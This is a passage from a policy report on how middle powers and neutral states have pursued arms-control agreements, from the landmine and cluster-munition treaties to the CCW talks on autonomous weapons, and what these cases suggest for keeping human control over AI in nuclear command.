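By then Norway had a new, Conservative-led government, which did not sign the pledge. In 2016 it voted against opening negotiations, and it did not attend them. A government review in 2018 concluded that joining the resulting treaty would conflict with Norway's commitments to NATO. Norway had chosen the topic of the first conference, but it could not control how Mexico and Austria used the findings. An allied government considering a conference on AI in nuclear command might reasonably fear the same outcome.

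The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons left allies under nuclear protection almost no room to join. Besides banning possession, it forbids members to host another state's nuclear weapons or to assist or encourage anything it prohibits. Membership would rule out nuclear bases and make much of the work of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group hard to defend. Japan attended the opening day of the negotiations in March 2017 to say that it would not take part.

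The Netherlands took part throughout the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons because its parliament, after a petition by Dutch citizens, had pressed the government to work for a ban. On 7 July 2017 it cast the only vote against the treaty, which passed with 122 votes in favour and Singapore abstaining. The Dutch delegation said the text was incompatible with NATO obligations, had weak verification provisions and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dutch participation did not make the text acceptable to NATO. But the Netherlands had ignored an explicit American request to stay out and suffered no obvious penalty, which suggests that a determined parliament can give an ally more freedom to act.

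The treaty took effect in 2021, and its members now also use it to raise AI. In early December 2026 they ended a conference at the UN by calling for nuclear weapons to stay under human control, as reported in Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). No nuclear power attended. The series that Norway opened has therefore produced a permanent forum on nuclear risk, but neither Norway nor any nuclear-armed state has joined it.

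### Projects that stayed closer to alliance policy

Australia sponsored bolder ideas than it could adopt by setting up a commission whose members served in a personal capacity. Prime Minister Paul Keating established the Canberra Commission in November 1995, while France was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific, to propose steps towards a world without them. Its 17 members included Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary; General Lee Butler, who had commanded American strategic nuclear forces; a former French prime minister; and experts from Russia and China.

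The commission reported in August 1996. It recommended taking nuclear forces off alert, removing warheads from their delivery systems, ending tests and agreeing not to use nuclear weapons first. The first two steps would have given leaders far more time to assess a warning than the few minutes they have under current American plans. They also went well beyond American policy. Australia could accept this because the recommendations were the commissioners' own.

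That independence also made the report easy to neglect. Keating lost an election in March 1996, and his successor, John Howard, passed the report to the UN but did little to promote it. No nuclear-armed state adopted its programme, and the report mainly influenced other middle powers. When eight of them founded the New Agenda Coalition in 1998, they quoted the commission's argument that states cannot keep nuclear weapons forever without eventually using them. The Dutch government's Global Commission on military AI had a similarly limited effect at A Coruña.

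The later history of the New Agenda Coalition also shows how governments change once they move towards an alliance. Two of its founders, Slovenia and Sweden, have since joined NATO, and both opposed the coalition's resolution in the 2025 committee vote. The six founders still in the coalition, none in NATO, sponsored it. NATO membership cannot be the only reason for this split, since Slovenia left the coalition within months of helping to found it and Sweden left eleven years before joining NATO.

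Australia and Japan tried a more cautious approach in 2010 with the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. It now has twelve members: Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The group asked the P5 to be more open about their arsenals and gave them a draft reporting form. The five did not adopt it, but in 2014 each submitted a report under common headings they had agreed among themselves. The group achieved this small but real result by asking for information rather than reductions. In 2025, however, New Zealand's delegate said that despite more discussion of transparency, her government had yet to see new steps such as additional figures on nuclear weapons.

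Japan has submitted a disarmament resolution every year since 1994, in another attempt to stay on good terms with everyone. Before the 2025 vote, its diplomats met the Arab states in Geneva and strengthened a paragraph on nuclear-free zones, which the Arab states then supported instead of abstaining. A convener needs to do this kind of work. Delegations still demanded separate votes on 18 paragraphs. Austria's delegate complained that the step-by-step approach had been stuck on its first step for nearly two decades, and Egypt's delegate called the resolution a continuing source of division.

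Japan's caution did not gain it the support of the nuclear-armed states either. The United States abstained, citing language on gender and development among other things, and France abstained because the text mentioned the ban treaty. China voted no, objecting to a new reference to the three states with the largest arsenals. Its delegate said the reference would help "a certain nuclear superpower" avoid its own duty to disarm. Japan's alliance with the United States thus brought it suspicion from China but did not secure the American vote.

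### Pairing an ally with an outsider

An ally might ease this problem by sharing the lead with a state outside the nuclear alliances. The ally would know what its protector can accept, and the partner would reassure governments that suspect the ally of acting for the protector. Several disarmament texts already have such mixed sponsors. The table compares them with texts led only by allies and with Mexico's, using vote totals from the full Assembly compiled by Reaching Critical Will.

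| Subject in 2025 | Lead sponsors | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Australia, Mexico, New Zealand | 176 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifying disarmament | Brazil, Norway | 170 | 2 | 2 |
| Military AI | Netherlands, South Korea | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on making bomb material | Canada, Germany, Netherlands | 166 | 2 | 9 |
| Steps towards disarmament | Japan | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| AI in nuclear command | Mexico | 118 | 9 | 44 |

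The two mixed teams did best, but only slightly better than two teams made up entirely of allies. The subject probably mattered more than the makeup of the team. Allies and non-allies have long agreed that nuclear tests should stop and that someone should work out how to verify disarmament. The text on bomb material required even less of states, since it only kept the issue on the agenda.

Large majorities also do not bring in the states that matter most. Australia's delegate said that 178 countries had ratified the test ban treaty, but it cannot enter into force until several named states, including the United States and China, ratify it. The American delegate said that Washington was not currently pursuing ratification. Mixed sponsorship can help allies and the wider UN majority agree, but a protector or its rival can still refuse, as both did over the verification group.

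Membership of the same group does not guarantee agreement either. Mexico has worked with Australia, Japan and other allies in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative for more than a decade. Yet on Mexico's AI resolution, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Turkey abstained, while Australia, Chile, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates voted yes. Despite their history of working together, the members divided according to whether they rely on nuclear weapons, with Australia again the exception.

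Even so, AI in nuclear command may suit a pairing of an ally and a non-ally better than a ban did. Australia and Mexico already sponsor one resolution together, Japan has offered Mexico further talks, and Belgium and Canada voted to keep the subject on the agenda. A joint text could start from the French, British and American promise of human control, so that an ally could sponsor it without contradicting its protector.

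Mexico would have to accept a text with less on disarmament, and Egypt already thinks it gave up too much. The ally would have to accept a public follow-up that its protector may dislike. Without some follow-up, the text would only repeat a promise, and a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could easily support it.

### Whether doubts about American protection help

Since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, many allied governments have questioned how far they can rely on the United States. In theory, this could make them less deferential, because they expect less protection in return. Most have been willing to outvote the United States at the UN, as they did on the verification group and on military AI.

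Washington has treated some of these disagreements as harmless. In 2025 the American delegate voted against the test ban resolution but said the vote did not reflect on the US commitment to its "Australian allies". The delegate gave Japan a similar assurance about its disarmament text. Allies could quote these assurances when they want to sponsor something Washington dislikes. They would be risking more than Washington, though, because Australia, for example, depends on American protection far more than the United States depends on Australia.

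Doubt about the American guarantee seems to have made allies more careful about nuclear forces themselves. European governments that share this doubt have mostly looked for more nuclear protection. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons might help to protect other European countries, and the German and Polish leaders welcomed the discussion. That July, France and the United Kingdom agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. But both countries voted against Mexico's resolution, so an ally that turns to either of them for extra protection has another nuclear-armed government that it would rather not offend.

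Attendance at the nuclear ban treaty's meetings shows the same pattern. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in March 2025. Fear of Russia is at least as likely a reason for their absence as doubt about Washington. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and governments that want the option of using such mines again are unlikely to lead a campaign for nuclear restraint.

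But the limits vary among allies, and some have secured lasting exceptions. Spain's delegate reminded the First Committee in 2025 that the country has barred nuclear weapons from its territory since 1976. The Spanish parliament repeated the ban when Spain was joining NATO, and voters approved it in a 1986 referendum. Spain has therefore had both NATO's protection and its own nuclear policy for four decades. That history would have given it some standing to raise nuclear command at A Coruña, but the summit text left the subject out.

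## What agreements made without the major military powers achieved

Canada and Norway, both NATO members, led the best-known weapons treaties completed without the United States, China and Russia. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlaws antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outlaws weapons that open in the air and scatter small explosives, many of which fail to go off and can later kill whoever disturbs them. Hiebert hopes that the military powers will one day accept a code for military AI that middle powers wrote without them. The two treaties are relevant to that hope because countries outside them have had nearly three decades to respond to the first and eighteen years to respond to the second.

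### Fourteen months to a landmine treaty

Campaigners called for a ban on landmines before any government had a plan for one. Six non-governmental organisations founded their joint campaign in October 1992 after seeing what mines did to the communities where they worked, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Governments took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In May 1996 its parties agreed on tighter limits on mines but not a ban, because decisions required consensus and any party could block one.

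Canada then hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that said they wanted a ban. Fifty took part fully and 24 observed. On 5 October 1996, the closing day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. He had told the campaign and a few others in advance, but most delegations first heard the idea in his speech. Some were annoyed, but they could hardly object to a deadline after calling for a ban for three days.

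Austria drafted the landmine treaty and invited states to discuss the text in Vienna in February 1997. In June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels in favour of a complete ban, and Norway hosted the final negotiation in Oslo that September. None of these meetings was a UN conference. A core group steered the work between meetings. It included NATO members (Canada, Norway and Belgium) and states outside any nuclear alliance (Austria, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland).

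Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could negotiate the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in Oslo in 1997, though others could observe. Delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. The United States accepted these terms in August and arrived with several demands, including an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and an easier way to withdraw. Any of these could have held up the treaty in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, but in Oslo the American delegation found too little support and dropped its proposals. The conference adopted the text without a vote on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December.

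Campaigners attended the Oslo conference as observers, spoke there, and told reporters which governments were asking for exceptions. The signing deadline made this easier, because a newspaper can report whether its own government will sign on a particular day.

### Norway repeats the method

Norway acted in November 2006, when the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. It brought 49 governments to Oslo the following February, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Campaigners were again ready, having launched a coalition of non-governmental organisations in November 2003, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

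| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Core group | Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Switzerland and others | Austria, Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Peru |
| Condition for negotiating | Endorse the Brussels declaration | Endorse a declaration agreed in Wellington |
| If consensus failed | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority |
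| Text adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Signatures at the opening | 122 | 94 |

In Oslo, states promised to ban only cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", so a government could join before it knew which of its weapons it would lose. States spent the next year arguing about which weapons the ban would cover. The British armed forces wanted to keep one type, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled them in the last week of the Dublin conference. The United States was not in Dublin, but its allies would not accept a treaty that made joint operations with American forces illegal. They insisted on an article that lets members fight alongside a state that uses cluster munitions, provided they try to discourage that state from using them.

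The hosts of the treaty talks gave nobody a veto, set a deadline for a binding text, and required governments to accept its aim before helping to write it. These rules stopped opponents from weakening the treaties but gave them no reason to feel bound by the result. Egypt and Iran still complain at the UN that governments negotiated the mine treaty outside it. REAIM also gives nobody a veto, but its hosts have never set such a deadline or required governments to accept its aim in advance.

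### What the members gave up

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
| Outsiders that produce or reserve the right to | 12 in late 2025 | 18 |
| Use by members | Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia | None confirmed |
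| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |

The figures for mines come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), and those for cluster munitions come from Mines Action Canada (2026). The stockpile figures are the strongest evidence that the treaties had an effect, because a government that changes its mind cannot use mines it has already destroyed. The exceptions are Greece and Ukraine, which still hold mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010, respectively.

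Members also keep clearing land. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The campaign's researchers recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, but the number then rose with new wars. About half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups' homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, compared with 1,540 from factory-made mines, and a treaty among governments has little influence over the people who make them. Cluster munition casualties are even more concentrated, with 927 of the 1,063 in 2025 occurring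 in Ukraine. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has joined the cluster munition treaty.

The treaties may have reflected existing preferences more than they changed them, partly because the states that joined tended to be those that needed these weapons least. But the United Kingdom gave up a weapon its armed forces had asked to keep, and it and France joined both treaties without waiting for the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council.

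### What the United States did from outside

American policy on mines has moved toward and away from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty several times. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that. Researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines took the United States off their list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after the first Trump administration reversed the policy, and removed it again when Biden banned production in June 2022.

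Biden's policy is the clearest sign of the treaty's influence on a country that had refused to sign it. Under the policy, the United States promised that, except on the Korean Peninsula, it would "not assist, encourage, or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. Those verbs come from the treaty's first article.

The promise lasted less than two and a half years. In November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would give Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and in December it announced a second transfer. Ukraine belongs to the treaty, which forbids it to acquire such mines. The administration had already begun sending Ukraine cluster munitions. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports at least seven announced transfers between July 2023 and October 2024.

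In December 2025, under the second Trump administration, the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty, joined only by Russia (Handicap International, *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026*, 2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies. One of the companies is from Bulgaria, a member of the treaty.

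### What other outsiders did

Egypt, Israel and Nepal have stopped making antipersonnel mines without joining the treaty that bans them. More than a dozen countries joined after voting for the yearly UN resolution that supports the treaty, which suggests a vote can be a step towards membership. The resolution received 142 votes in favour in 1997 and 173 in 2024. Singapore votes for it while insisting on its right to keep mines. The country's only known mine producer, the government-linked firm Singapore Technologies Engineering, said in 2015 that it had stopped making them.

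Other countries that have not joined the mine treaty have continued to acquire, develop or use mines. India's army received the first of 700,000 new domestically made mines at the end of 2021. In October 2024, a South Korean company displayed artillery shells that scatter antipersonnel mines, and the country's procurement agency plans mass production for 2030 and 2031. Myanmar's armed forces have used mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began its reports in 1999.

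Russia shows no sign of restraint. It has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since February 2022, including some with markings that date them to as recently as 2021. It abstained on the UN resolution for decades, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against. The picture is similar for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

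These norms therefore influence some non-members, mostly governments that face criticism at home and have no urgent use for the weapon. The norms have had little effect on states at war. The American transfers are the most discouraging case for anyone who hopes the norms will gain influence over time, because the United States had behaved much like a member for most of three decades and changed course when a partner was short of ammunition and losing ground.

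### Why Russia's neighbours left

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. In September 2025, Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, warned of "a wider domino effect" in a statement that the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) published. States were already withdrawing from the mine treaty by then. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

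In March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Finland's prime minister conceded his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for one.

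The ministers' own armed forces had recently given different advice. In 2022 the Finnish military said it did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued in January 2024 that other weapons worked better, that mines would not stop mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock in peacetime would take too many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The technical case for mines can hardly have changed so much in a few months. The ministers may have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they were ruling nothing out.

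Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). In October 2024, Finland and the other Nordic countries were still urging every state to join the treaty banning these mines.

Ukraine cannot leave the Mine Ban Treaty in the same way, because a member at war stays bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from its obligations under the general law of treaties. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances" and that states joining a weapons treaty must expect wars. The campaign's reading of the text seems right, but Ukraine has kept to its decision, and there are increasing signs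 that its forces use mines.

The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are a warning for any group of states that wants to make an agreement without the major military powers. The states that left had been willing to give up mines while they felt safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, their main argument for leaving was that Russia had never joined the treaty.

### How AI in command systems differs from a mine

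Landmines leave physical evidence that can be examined when a country is accused of breaking the treaty that bans them. After several Thai soldiers lost feet or legs on the Cambodian border in July and August 2025, Thailand recovered and photographed mines from the area and used the treaty's procedure to ask Cambodia for an explanation. A British-based specialist judged from the pictures that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia, also a member of the treaty, says the mines were old and that nobody has investigated independently. The evidence did not settle the dispute, but it gave both governments and outside experts something to argue over.

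Software that ranks missile warnings does not leave physical evidence for outsiders to find, as landmines do. Outsiders cannot count copies of it, and an update can change what it does the day after an inspection. Military systems can also stay secret for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Groups like the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, whose yearly reports have become the mine treaty's main monitoring system, rely on public information, so they would have very little to work with.

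Mines were also easier to give up than AI in command systems would be. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, which found that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much military difference. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders publicly supported a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. There is no comparable body of military opinion that AI is useless in command systems. Some AI tools might even lower the risk of a false alarm, which would make it hard for a campaign to stigmatise them.

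Campaigners for an agreement on military AI and nuclear risk would also have fewer victims to point to. People injured by mines spoke at the mine-ban conferences and lobbied delegates in person. Survivors of nuclear explosions can describe what a nuclear war would do, but nobody has yet suffered a nuclear attack that AI caused.

The mine treaty contains one drafting lesson that applies to software. It bans any munition designed to explode when a person approaches, however sophisticated its sensor. Russian designers said in 2015 that their new POM-3 mine could tell soldiers from civilians by the vibration of their footsteps, but even if true, this made no difference to the mine's legal status. A ban on machines starting a launch would be simpler than a rule that AI in nuclear command must be "reliable" or "well tested", which would require outsiders to judge secret systems. Mexico's resolution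 comes close to such a ban. But few governments say they want automated launch, so the ban would change less than a reliability rule would.

### What could still work without the major powers

Stigma could work against automated launch for the same reason. Leaders of all P5 states have endorsed human control in some form, so a government that boasted of a fully automatic system would publicly contradict itself. But a secret system escapes stigma until someone reveals it, and if commanders quietly come to rely more on software, that may never look like a violation.

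Allies also have some influence over the forces they work with. After Italy, Norway and Spain joined the mine treaty, the United States removed the antipersonnel mines it had stored there, but Germany and Japan held that American stocks on their soil were outside their control. Canada and Australia face a similar choice about missile warning. Either could ask how American software uses data from the equipment it helps run or hosts, and could insist on its own tests as a condition for new equipment. Even if the answers stayed private, it would learn more than any outsider now does. However, an ally that values its access may prefer not to ask, and allies readily wrote exceptions for joint operations into the cluster munition treaty.

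Procurement rules like those Ariga proposes would apply more widely, because a supplier might find it cheaper to meet them in every version of a product, including the one it sells to the Pentagon. This is more likely to work for targeting or intelligence software, which firms sell to many armies, than for nuclear command systems, which each nuclear-armed state builds for itself, though some commercial components may be used in both. The approach is difficult because the Pentagon is a much bigger customer than any ally and now wants new models within weeks.

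Companies have sometimes left a weapons business under pressure from investors and public opinion. Norway's state investment fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering over mines in 2002, and the firm said in 2015 that it had quit. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. Such exits can be reversed. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had ceased production, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

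AI companies are harder to influence in this way, because the same model can draft a hospital letter and summarise an intelligence report. An investor who wants to avoid military uses would have to avoid most of the industry. Company promises are also easy to withdraw. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in February 2025. And a supplier may not know what a customer does with its product on a classified network.

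These pressures cannot change how Russia or China processes a missile warning, because neither country buys such systems from middle powers or shares them with their allies. A group of willing states also cannot arrange a hotline between two rivals outside it, or assure one of them that the other has kept a person in charge.

The Baltic and Finnish withdrawals also suggest that a willing group's agreement to test its own software and record the failures has a better chance of surviving a crisis than a one-sided ban. A promise to give up a useful weapon became hard to defend at home once Russia had invaded a neighbour, whereas a commitment to testing depends less on what Russia does.

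## How rival powers were brought into talks

In October 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations. Ireland had been a member for less than three years and belonged to no military alliance. Ten years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was based on his idea. Such cases matter for military AI because an agreement among willing states cannot bring two rivals together if both stay out of it.

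### Ireland's four attempts

Aiken began by asking the General Assembly for a committee to study the danger of more states acquiring nuclear weapons. Too few governments supported this, so he withdrew the draft. Before doing so, he had the First Committee vote on a single paragraph that recognised the danger. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions.

In 1959 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed that disarmament negotiators consider an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would keep control of them and other states would not make any. The United States voted in favour. The Soviet Union abstained because the agreement would still let the United States station weapons in allied countries as long as Americans controlled them. In 1960 Aiken asked the nuclear-armed states to refrain voluntarily from spreading the weapons while they negotiated a permanent agreement.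 This time the Soviet Union voted in favour, and the United States abstained because nobody could verify such a promise. Ireland's 1961 resolution dropped the interim promise and asked all states to work for a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the resolution because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and Washington expected more countries to follow France, which had first tested one in 1960. The resolution also required little of either. Nuclear-armed states were not to "relinquish control" of their weapons, which allowed the United States to keep its bombs in Europe. A Swedish resolution of the same day explored whether states without nuclear weapons might refuse to host other countries' weapons. The United States voted against it, and no treaty followed.

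Even after Ireland's resolution, the United States and the Soviet Union argued until 1966 over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, which Washington eventually gave up. They presented identical draft treaties in August 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Non-aligned states had pressed for disarmament in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, but they got only a promise of negotiations in good faith, with no deadline. France and China did not join until 1992.

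### Neutral states between two alliances

In May 1969 Finland offered to host a conference on European security. The Soviet Union had wanted one since 1954, to confirm the borders drawn after the Second World War. NATO governments were wary, but they joined after Moscow accepted American and Canadian participation and the four occupying powers reached an agreement on Berlin, on the understanding that human rights would also be discussed. The talks therefore offered each side something the other was reluctant to concede.

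The 35 states that negotiated the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 worked by consensus, defined as the absence of any objection, and formally took part as equals outside their alliances. This allowed diplomats from a group of nine neutral and non-aligned states, including Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, to suggest compromises that an American or Soviet delegate could not propose without appearing to retreat. The Act gave the Soviet Union the sentence it wanted on borders and the West commitments on human rights. It also contained the first confidence-building measures, which provided for advance notice of large military exercises.

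These were weak, and the neutral states' most useful work came later. At a follow-up meeting in Madrid, they offered a complete draft of the closing document in December 1981, three days after Poland's government imposed martial law. East-West relations were so bad that the meeting nearly collapsed. The neutrals helped arrange an eight-month recess and then revised their draft, which became the basis of the final text in 1983. Decisions required consensus, which let even a state as small as Malta delay the ending for weeks because it wanted a conference on the Mediterranean.

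The Madrid text called for a new conference in Stockholm and required its measures to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and to apply to Europe as far as the Urals. The conference opened in January 1984 and ended in September 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops |
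| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them | Required from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each state |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

Both sides gave up demands. NATO had asked for notice of exercises with as few as 6,000 troops. The Soviet Union had wanted a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and notice of independent naval and air exercises, which the West refused. The agreement left out nuclear forces and still let states put troops on alert without warning, provided they announced it when the movement began.

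In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Moscow had long treated inspection as spying, and the deal that allowed it became possible when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm in August 1986 to accept it. The neutral states deserve part of the credit because they had kept a meeting and a draft ready, but they did not cause the change in Soviet policy.

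### Restating the law on private soldiers

Switzerland chose an easier subject in 2006, when it and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) invited governments to discuss private military and security companies. Many people thought these companies operated in a legal vacuum. Seventeen states finished the Montreux Document in September 2008. They included the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of the contractors worked.

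The Montreux Document has 27 statements of law that already applied to states and companies, followed by more than 70 good practices, such as vetting staff and making sure that victims can complain. Its preface makes clear that it creates no new obligations. The United States relied on contractors in Iraq, and guards from one American firm, Blackwater, had killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in September 2007. By taking part, it could show that the law covered contractors without accepting new obligations. China had little to lose by taking part, since it used few such firms at the time.

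The tradeoff was that the document could not forbid anything that was still legal, but later work built on it. Companies signed their own code of conduct in 2010, and an association to oversee it followed in 2013. The US State Department made membership in the association a condition for some of its contracts. Nearly 60 states now support the document, but Russia, whose Wagner Group later became the most notorious company of this kind, does not.

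### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The ongoing Geneva talks on autonomous weapons resemble all three of these cases. The CCW's parties began with informal meetings in 2014. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts open to every party (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions on using weapons.

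The consensus rule gives each of the 128 parties a veto. In December 2021 many countries wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but the meeting ended without one. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, by the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2021), lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among those opposed.

Many governments accept this rule because of which states take part. India's delegate said in September 2026 that the CCW was the right place because it "[brings] together major military powers alongside a wider membership", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Korea and Japan made similar arguments. Unlike REAIM or the 2026 exchanges on military AI, the CCW included both Russia and the United States, along with China, India, Israel and Pakistan.

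### The Dutch chair's rolling text

In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so nobody had to say in advance whether the result would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. After the first session of 2024 he combined the delegations' proposals into one draft, the "rolling text", and rewrote it after each round. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over the three years, and he held many private consultations in between.

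By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had five parts: a description of the weapons, the law that applies, prohibitions and limits, precautions such as testing, and accountability. All of it was provisional until states agreed on the whole text. Its structure followed the "two-tier" approach, under which states would not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and would limit how they use the rest, for example by restricting the area or length of an operation.

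*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes what divided the delegations in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which most others wanted to delete because a weapon that wounds people or destroys buildings raises the same legal questions. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify a target as well as select and engage it, which others thought too narrow. Most states could accept the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But Austria and Pakistan held that existing law already requires such control, while the United States regarded it only as useful guidance for obeying the law.

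In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement on behalf of 42 parties that considered the text good enough to start negotiating from. The signatories included France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and 17 members of NATO. Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden signed the statement but abstained a few weeks later on Mexico's resolution about nuclear command. They were evidently willing to press Washington in public about conventional weapons. The statement did not specify whether the new instrument should be binding, which also helped.

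Reaching Critical Will reports that the group repeated its statement in a paper for that November's annual meeting of the parties, which skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes. But support kept growing, and by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

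### Austria's second route

Austria meanwhile took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It led resolutions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each won more than 150 votes. Russia opposed all three, and the United States opposed the last. The 2023 resolution requested that the Secretary-General collect states' views. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, according to Bruun and colleagues. Delegates discussed matters that the CCW's focus on the laws of war tends to exclude, such as police use of these weapons and the risk that armed groups would obtain them.

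These resolutions gave the majority another forum to turn to if the Geneva talks failed. In September 2026, Russia's delegate told the other parties that discussing the issue in any other forum would be counterproductive, which suggests that Russia took that possibility seriously. But most states that spoke in New York said they still preferred the CCW, and South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. These stated preferences weakened any threat to leave the CCW.

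### What the September text left out

According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch decided not to discuss what came next in the final year's meetings, so that the experts would argue only about substance. He circulated a full draft in July. On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, he presented a shorter version and explained each change.

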